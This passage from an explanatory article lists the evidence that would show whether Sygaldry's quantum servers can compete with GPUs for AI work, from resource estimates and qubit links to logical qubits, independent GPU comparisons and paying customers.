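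2. A full resource estimate. This would give the number of logical and physical qubits, the number of gates, the running time and the energy needed for that workload, including data loading and failed attempts. Sygaldry has not published one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that a quantum computer could load the compressed states from their simulations with fairly short circuits, and other researchers have already done this on hardware for some distributions. That might allow an early demonstration. However, a classical computer would already have calculated the state, so the demonstration would not show a speedup.

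3. A working link between qubit types. The evidence would be a measurement of how many entangled pairs the link makes per second and how accurate they are, using the two types of qubit planned for the server. It should come from a complete link, because good results from separate parts leave out the losses between them. DARPA's target of 10 million transfers a second at 99.9 per cent fidelity is a useful comparison, although Sygaldry's design may need less.

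4. Logical qubits. Sygaldry would have to show that its logical error rate falls as it adds physical qubits, with the decoder keeping up during a long run. It would then need to perform gates between logical qubits and move one from one qubit type to another without losing most of the benefit of error correction.

5. An end-to-end comparison with GPUs. An independent group would run the named workload on both systems under fair conditions and publish the total time, energy and cost. A result at several problem sizes would be more convincing than a single win, because it would show whether the advantage grows as the theory predicts.

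6. A paying customer. The best evidence would be a company with no stake in Sygaldry that uses the server for regular AI work and renews its contract because the server saves time or money. Early sales may prove much less. Rigetti Computing's revenue, for example, comes mostly from government research contracts, and research laboratories often buy quantum computers to learn how to use them. Sygaldry could earn money that way well before its servers can compete with GPUs.
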